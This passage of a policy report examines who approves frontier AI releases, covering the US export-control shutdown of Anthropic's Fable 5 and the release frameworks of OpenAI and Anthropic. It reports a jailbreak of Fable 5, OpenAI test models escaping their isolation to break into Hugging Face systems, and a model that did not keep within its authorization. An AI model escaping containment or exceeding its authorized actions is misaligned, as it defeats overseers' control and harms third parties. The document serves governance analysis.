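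The Congressional Research Service points out that a dangerous model could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short. Still, the benchmark may prove to be the most useful part of the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" while building the measurement that any mandatory system would need.

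### How Fable 5 went offline

Officials were already approving users of one model before the order. In April Anthropic released its Mythos model to only 12 American companies, because it could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic later added about 40 companies in consultation with security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. By then the list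 had damaged trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

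Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and Amazon had told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. By Axios's count, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

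On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic refused. At President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realized that it would force him to take the models offline and called Lutnick back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

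The Decoder places the 90 minutes after the letter instead of before it. The earlier time seems more likely because it comes from a source inside the company, and Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the letter.

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use the models. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the license requirement also covered its own foreign employees, so it switched the models off for everyone.

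### What the officials had seen

The administration's case was serious. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

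Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that it had received only verbal evidence. As it understood the technique, a user asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and judged the government's response disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

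Both sides could be right about what the demonstration contained, but they disagreed about what else the same trick would unlock. If a weaker model can find the same flaws, the demonstration is poor evidence of danger. However, Fable was built on a model far more capable at hacking, and somebody might have used the trick on a harder target. More testing could have settled the question, but officials had about a day between Jassy's call and the deadline.

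It is also unclear who assessed the evidence. Digital Today reports that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that risk assessment belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, according to S&P Global (2026). A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention. These accounts are compatible, but the government has not published the results, so outsiders cannot check whether the testing came before or after the letter.

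The best argument for acting first is that a company can restore a model but can't undo an attack on a hospital. A pause of a few days to run tests would have done fairly little harm, and Anthropic could have agreed to one. But the harm grew with each further day, and the letter would stay in force, with no end date, until the bureau replaced it with another.

### The legal power and the missing appeal

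Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it now needs an export license. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. They take effect without public notice or comment, and Kessler told the committee that they also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. Anthropic would therefore have needed approval from more departments to get a license than Lutnick needed to require one.

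The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses in a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second an odd choice for an order that covered all foreign nationals, whatever their country or occupation, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant.

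It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it decided that potential access alone to a technology does not count as receiving it. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating access as an export is "a considerable stretch".

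The government responds that a foreign company could send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the replies, which would transfer some of the technology in practice. It also argues that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But he points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

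Anthropic had no good way to appeal. It could apply for a license from the department that had just imposed the requirement. It could also sue, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, which left mainly constitutional claims and the argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed a lawsuit on similar grounds on June 23, and the controls ended a week later.

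### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and they were meeting officials by June 14, but the talks stalled on June 16. On June 17, Trump and Amodei attended the same discussion at the G7 summit in France, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat next to the president. The next day, members of the House wrote to Lutnick about what they called a significant new use of export control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

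CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards inadequate, and the company made more. According to Axios, the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part in the technical talks. One source told Axios that the talks involved far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical problem.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter names the partners in an annex and also exempts Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

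Anthropic accepted conditions, agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "future models", according to Lutnick's letter in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also installed new classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. For some weeks, these would send certain ordinary coding tasks to an older model, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

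According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That wording describes the department as an approver, four weeks after an order that said it did not create one. Lutnick's signature makes him the easiest person for Congress to question. But a US official told Axios that various unnamed agency heads had also approved the changes and that the president had directed Lutnick's original call.

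No published letter or statement shows an official accepting the risk of returning Fable to sale. Anthropic had said publicly that no company could make safeguards that stop every jailbreak, so Fable went back on sale with some jailbreaks still undiscovered. Someone in the government must have judged this risk acceptable on July 1, having rejected it on June 12. No one has publicly explained how much the risk fell between those dates or how much remained.

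### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, the day of Lutnick's first easing letter. Instead it launched a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and had limited the launch at the government's request (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Altman introduced the change on X as "bad news".

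According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access. Altman objected to the government "picking the customers", not to extensive safety testing.

It is unclear how much the government had to do with choosing the partners. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had shared their participation with the government. Stratfor describes them as vetted by the government, and PYMNTS reported that the administration would initially decide who got access. Choosing the partners would be a very different role for an official than reading a list and raising no objection.

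On July 3 the wider release was still on hold. OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with officials, and a source told Axios that the company could not see what the government was discussing with Anthropic. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. There is no public letter like the ones Lutnick sent to Anthropic, and neither the request nor the approval has been attributed to a named official.

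The arrangement looked a lot like the one in section 3, with early access for the government and a shared choice of first users. But officials were carrying out the review before they had finished writing the procedure, which the three departments had until August 1 to design. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had not published its procedures, standards or definitions.

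| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Lutnick signed, at the president's direction, and unnamed agency heads approved the return | Unnamed officials made the request and OpenAI agreed |
| Legal power | Export control law, in a use that lawyers dispute | None cited |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and unpublished government tests | Government access before launch, with no published findings |
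| Published criteria | None | None |
| Appeal | A license application to Commerce, or a lawsuit | No formal route, though OpenAI could in principle refuse |
| Length of restriction | 18 days | 12 days, to the reported green light |
| Official who accepted the remaining risk | None on the public record | None on the public record |

### A framework that nobody can read

In early August the administration finished the framework that the order required but decided not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In mid-October Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

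Some secrecy may be justified. If the government published the benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills worry the NSA. But this argument covers only the test questions and perhaps the threshold. Enemies seem unlikely to benefit from knowing which official decides, how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result. Section 564 of the food and drug law sets out most of these details for emergency medicines, and the FDA publishes its reasons, though sometimes late.

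The secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case. But the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and outsiders cannot compare how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI without knowing the criteria.

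### Voluntary review or licensing

The administration says the scheme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports that claim. No company has to offer the government a model, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Companies may still choose to take part because they get the government's help in finding dangerous flaws and can point to the review if something later goes wrong.

Critics say the result amounts to licensing. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would risk a fight with the White House. Officials' statements are stronger evidence than that prediction. On June 13 an administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied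 that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the order, according to S&P Global.

Together, those two statements describe a requirement with a penalty. It is less certain that the administration would apply it to a developer that simply did not take part. Anthropic was the only company to refuse a government request, and its refusal concerned a model already on sale, came before the framework existed, and followed months of hostility. OpenAI agreed, so its case does not show what would have happened if it had refused. But the threat may be enough to make companies comply. A company that knows an official can withdraw its product the same day he hears of a problem will ask him first, which makes him the approver even though no document names him as one.

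Licensing arguably needs a statute because no law on AI gives Commerce or the NSA power over releases, and American courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency takes on a power of great economic and political importance. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the process. On the night it shut the models down, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

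Members of both parties at Kessler's hearing were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to setting major policy by private letter. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

The concern about speed is valid. Export control letters exist because writing a rule can take months, and a dangerous model can spread in a day. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants mandatory disclosure and court review. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what should happen after the first few days, when there is time to write down reasons and let someone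 contest them.

Companies object that delay helps foreign competitors. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers. A delay of 12 or 18 days would rarely decide that competition, but a company that cannot predict how long a review will take has to plan for a longer one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force has a 120-day mandate and is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

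Section 3 of the June order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's appointment to that post could give the review a single head if he can overrule the other officials involved, who include Bessent, Lutnick, the Director of the NSA and the National Cyber Director. Otherwise, it could just add one more official to the list. So far, no published rule lets him overrule them.

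The Justice Department then announced its own task force on November 5. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions and serves as the department's contact point for Clayton's force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its main targets are people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters. The memorandum that created it does not give it a role in release decisions.

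In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with the White House. Most recently, on December 3, members of the administration's AI task force, presumably Clayton's, met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. They aim to have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a real danger after the summer's incidents.

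None of these commitments covers who may approve, delay or withdraw a model, nor does any public recommendation from the force. If its 120 days run from the announcement, they end on February 1, 2027, the day after the companies' boards are due to finish their first reviews.

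## How OpenAI and Anthropic approve their own releases

Despite these interventions, the company that built a frontier model normally decides whether to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written and published procedures for making that decision. Each company can amend its procedures at any time, and Anthropic once did so eight days before a major release.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing kind of attack significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find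 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

High models need adequate safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell them.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is unusually good at biology. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which can ask for deeper checks, such as having biologists try to misuse the model. If the group decides that the model has reached the High capability level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend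 release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and formally accepts the remaining risk.

The framework is clearer on the last point than the June executive order, which doesn't require anyone to accept the remaining risk. But the chief executive also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. A member who opposes a launch the chief executive wants will depend on him for reappointment within a year.

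OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. However, the framework does not require anyone to tell the committee about a release beforehand.

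For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI does not promise to publish the recommendation, so outsiders might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with California's AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Staff must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment, which is more than most of the waiver clauses for government AI require. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision. California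 can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as the one that counts, so promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework are probably harder to enforce.

### Ways around the advisory group

The Preparedness Framework has a "fast-track" clause, but it is meant to speed up the response to a danger. If researchers find an easy way past a model's biological safeguards a week after launch, the advisory group can take up the matter urgently, and its chair should work with the company's leaders on an immediate response.

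Under OpenAI's rules, its leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", so that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot "filibuster" a release. Delay is a reasonable worry, since the Marines' request for armored vehicles lapsed while a working group failed to finish its advice. But the clause is not limited to emergencies, and it does not require the chief executive to record his reasons or inform the board. The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons at least requires an urgent need and notice to Congress.

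Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area where a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

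The argument for the clause is that a strict safeguard achieves little if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model. But every developer can reason this way. Suppose one careless company releases a model that helps with pathogens, and four others relax their safeguards to slightly above its level. Each can truthfully claim that its own change added little risk, but together they have given an attacker four more models to try, and the industry's standard now depends on its least careful member. The clause requires a public acknowledgment, and OpenAI does not appear to have made one, so it has probably never used the clause.

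### The unfinished rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had decided to release the models, and the framework requires most of its approvals for deployment, which probably did not include a test in a sealed environment.

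On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company said most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. New monitoring checks every token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It increases computing needs by about 20 percent, and OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models.

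There is also some doubt about who prepares the advisory group's evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the Financial Times is right, the advisory group lost its specialist staff in the same month as the break-in.

The new framework had apparently still not appeared by November 10, when OpenAI's *Safety* page showed no replacement among its latest posts. Meanwhile, the company published parts of its new approach separately. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind the aviation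 and nuclear industries use. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This requires a decision at the point where the July damage happened, well before any release. But the post is vague about who decides. It says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every deployment it covers. The wording may be loose, or the company may make too many such decisions for the group to review them all. Until the rewrite appears, the public documents do not establish who must approve a model's move from research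 to internal use.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic (2026) publicly logs changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.3 on May 26. The original 2023 policy called for stronger protections as models became more capable and included a pledge to pause if the protections fell behind. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models.

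At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, decide whether to release a model, according to *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They then take their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. This account is three months older than version 3.0 of the policy, but Anthropic's log lists no change of approver since.

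Version 3.2, from April 2026, expanded the Trust's role. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. With this role, it is closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than OpenAI's advisory group is, because the executives it questions do not appoint its members.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the model | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, with results feeding into Risk Reports |
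| Recommending | Safety Advisory Group | Apparently no separate body, though the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the process |
| Approving and accepting the remaining risk | The chief executive or his designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Overseeing | The board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
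| Publishing | Test results and reasons for major releases | Risk Reports, safety roadmaps and test results for new models |

Anthropic has been fairly open about its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that a short deadline produces rushed tests. That reason is plausible, but a regulated company would have had to persuade its regulator of it.

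The timing of another change is harder to defend. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections it required for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and it may have been sensible, since few companies could stop a determined employee with the right access. But Anthropic narrowed its own requirement shortly before it had to meet it. By contrast, the FDA career staff who set the two-month standard for COVID-19 vaccines did not work for the applicant and set the standard before they saw any results.

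### From extreme emergencies to ordinary competition

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, included a note on extreme emergencies. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defense, Anthropic might substantially loosen its own restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

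By October 2024, a wider exception in Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it used the exception, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

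The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to act promptly to reduce risk to acceptable levels if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that could not be put in place at once. This provision for using temporary protections in place of the full ones, until those were ready, is the closest either company has come to an emergency authorization.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite removed its pledge to pause development. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification does not replace the pledge.

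Anthropic's reasoning has some force. If one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses money and influence it could have used for safety work. The argument is weaker if a pause would lead others to slow down too. A binding promise to pause puts pressure on rivals to match it, but a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead will seldom apply, because the best models overtake one another every few months.

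In exchange for the pledge, the public gets more information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that each Risk Report must assess the overall risk and the marginal risk added by Anthropic's own models, and give the company's reasons for continuing. If those reasons rest partly on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve. Anthropic can therefore declare that the industry as a whole is creating an unacceptable risk and still proceed. This candor is welcome, but the company would be accepting part of that risk on the public's behalf after calling it too high.

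### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy probably did not require the company to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. The policy's formal thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research, but not cyberattacks. The restriction looks like an early use of the freedom that Anthropic had spelled out that month in version 3.1 of the policy.

Anthropic announced the restriction and published its test results for the model. It did not publish a recommendation or say who had signed the decision, though under its usual procedure the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would sign. Nobody outside the company had a formal right to object. Federal officials approved a longer list of trusted organizations, but no law gave them that role.

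Restricting access to a model can also harm people. A small hospital network left off the list could not use Mythos to find weak points in its own systems, and it had nowhere to appeal. The hospital network may have benefited indirectly, because the 12 companies Anthropic chose first could use the model to repair software that millions of people rely on. But Anthropic, a private company, was deciding who got to defend themselves first, and it had published no criteria that an excluded organization could cite.

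### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model and that it was pausing some of the work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also said OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework two weeks before the rating, but still applied the old version, which it had just called outdated, to the most dangerous model it had ever rated.

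The second is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra, because it was monitoring the model's use of tools from August 7, so people were still running it. OpenAI could argue that Astra had not yet been rated Critical and that the September announcement included the safeguards required at that level. On a stricter reading, the halt should have begun in August, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership settles such questions, so the people who wanted to release Astra also decided what the halt clause required.

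OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk of severe harm, Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reports. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing this, so the group presumably recommended release. OpenAI promised to publish details of its testing when it launched the model. Amelia Glaese, the vice president overseeing safety work, and Saachi Jain, who also oversees safety, explained the decision to reporters, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, but neither was described as the approver. Glaese warned that the extra security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

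OpenAI began the release on September 3 with a limited group of organizations and said paying users would follow within days. It reserved the model's full cyber capabilities for a much smaller group. A staged release gives the approver evidence from actual use before the riskiest step, and it is easier to reverse than a general launch. But outsiders don't know what result at the first stage would have stopped the second, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was using the first stage to decide on the second or had already scheduled both.

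### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. In its November 18 post, OpenAI describes "holding back" the model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That suggests a delay rather than a cancellation, but the company has not published a release date or the results the model would have to achieve.

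This is the best evidence that OpenAI's process can stop the release of a valuable product. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was also pausing some of its training, so we can't tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release in a calmer year. OpenAI also didn't say who made the decision. The procedure worked as written if the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and the chief executive agreed, but if he acted alone, the refusal depended more on him than on the procedure.

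| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Selected partners only | Staged release, with limits on cyber use | Held back |
| Who recommended it | Not public | Presumably the Safety Advisory Group | Not public |
| Who approved it | Not named, presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not named, presumably the chief executive or his designee | Not named |
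| Who outside could object | Nobody formally, though officials reviewed a later list of users | Nobody formally, though the government could ask for changes | Nobody formally |
| What the company disclosed | The restriction, its reasons and test results | The Critical rating and the safeguards, with test details promised at launch | A brief reason |

No one outside the company had to agree in any of the three cases. The government can still intervene, as the June export controls on Fable 5 show, but it imposed those controls only after the model was on sale.

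### The White House Accord

Six AI companies and the White House signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It asks for internal controls, an outside auditor and a review by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had parts of this in place, through OpenAI's board committee and the power of Anthropic's Trust to send in outside reviewers. The other signatories assign the decision differently. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's framework had internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, senior leaders decided on releases after an internal review of the remaining risk.

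On November 16 OpenAI named four outside organizations that will examine its work: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company links these reviews to the accord, under which it "agreed to independent assessments" of its safety controls. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and one of monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

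Apollo Research will place a team of six in OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's announcement of the terms shows that the investigation depends heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

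These terms are better than most outside evaluators have had, but they fall short of the "employee-like access" to internal systems that Altman promised independent evaluators in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

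The restriction on conversations matters most when a decision is expedited. A written safety case can look complete even if an engineer thinks the tests were rushed, and an outsider is most likely to learn this by talking to the engineer. Under the published terms, none of the four can delay a release either. They can report on how OpenAI prepares its decisions, but the chief executive still approves releases.

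It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will count one of its four assessors as the auditor it has agreed to hire. Auditors normally check a company's controls against an agreed standard, and OpenAI says no such standard exists for embedded assessments.

California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, without waiting for their audits. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. OpenAI's leaders may have to explain in court how they approved their models' testing and use, months or years after making those decisions. Lawyers could demand documents that the assessors can only request.

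## Bills that would name an approving authority

OpenAI and Anthropic can approve their own releases because no federal statute gives that decision to anyone else. Five proposals from 2026 would give a named official, agency or judge, or an outside auditor, some say over frontier models. Only the American AI Security Act would require a government review before release. Three others would leave approval with the developer but let the government stop a model once it looks dangerous or has done damage. The fifth relies on audits.

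### Thirty days, and perhaps thirty more

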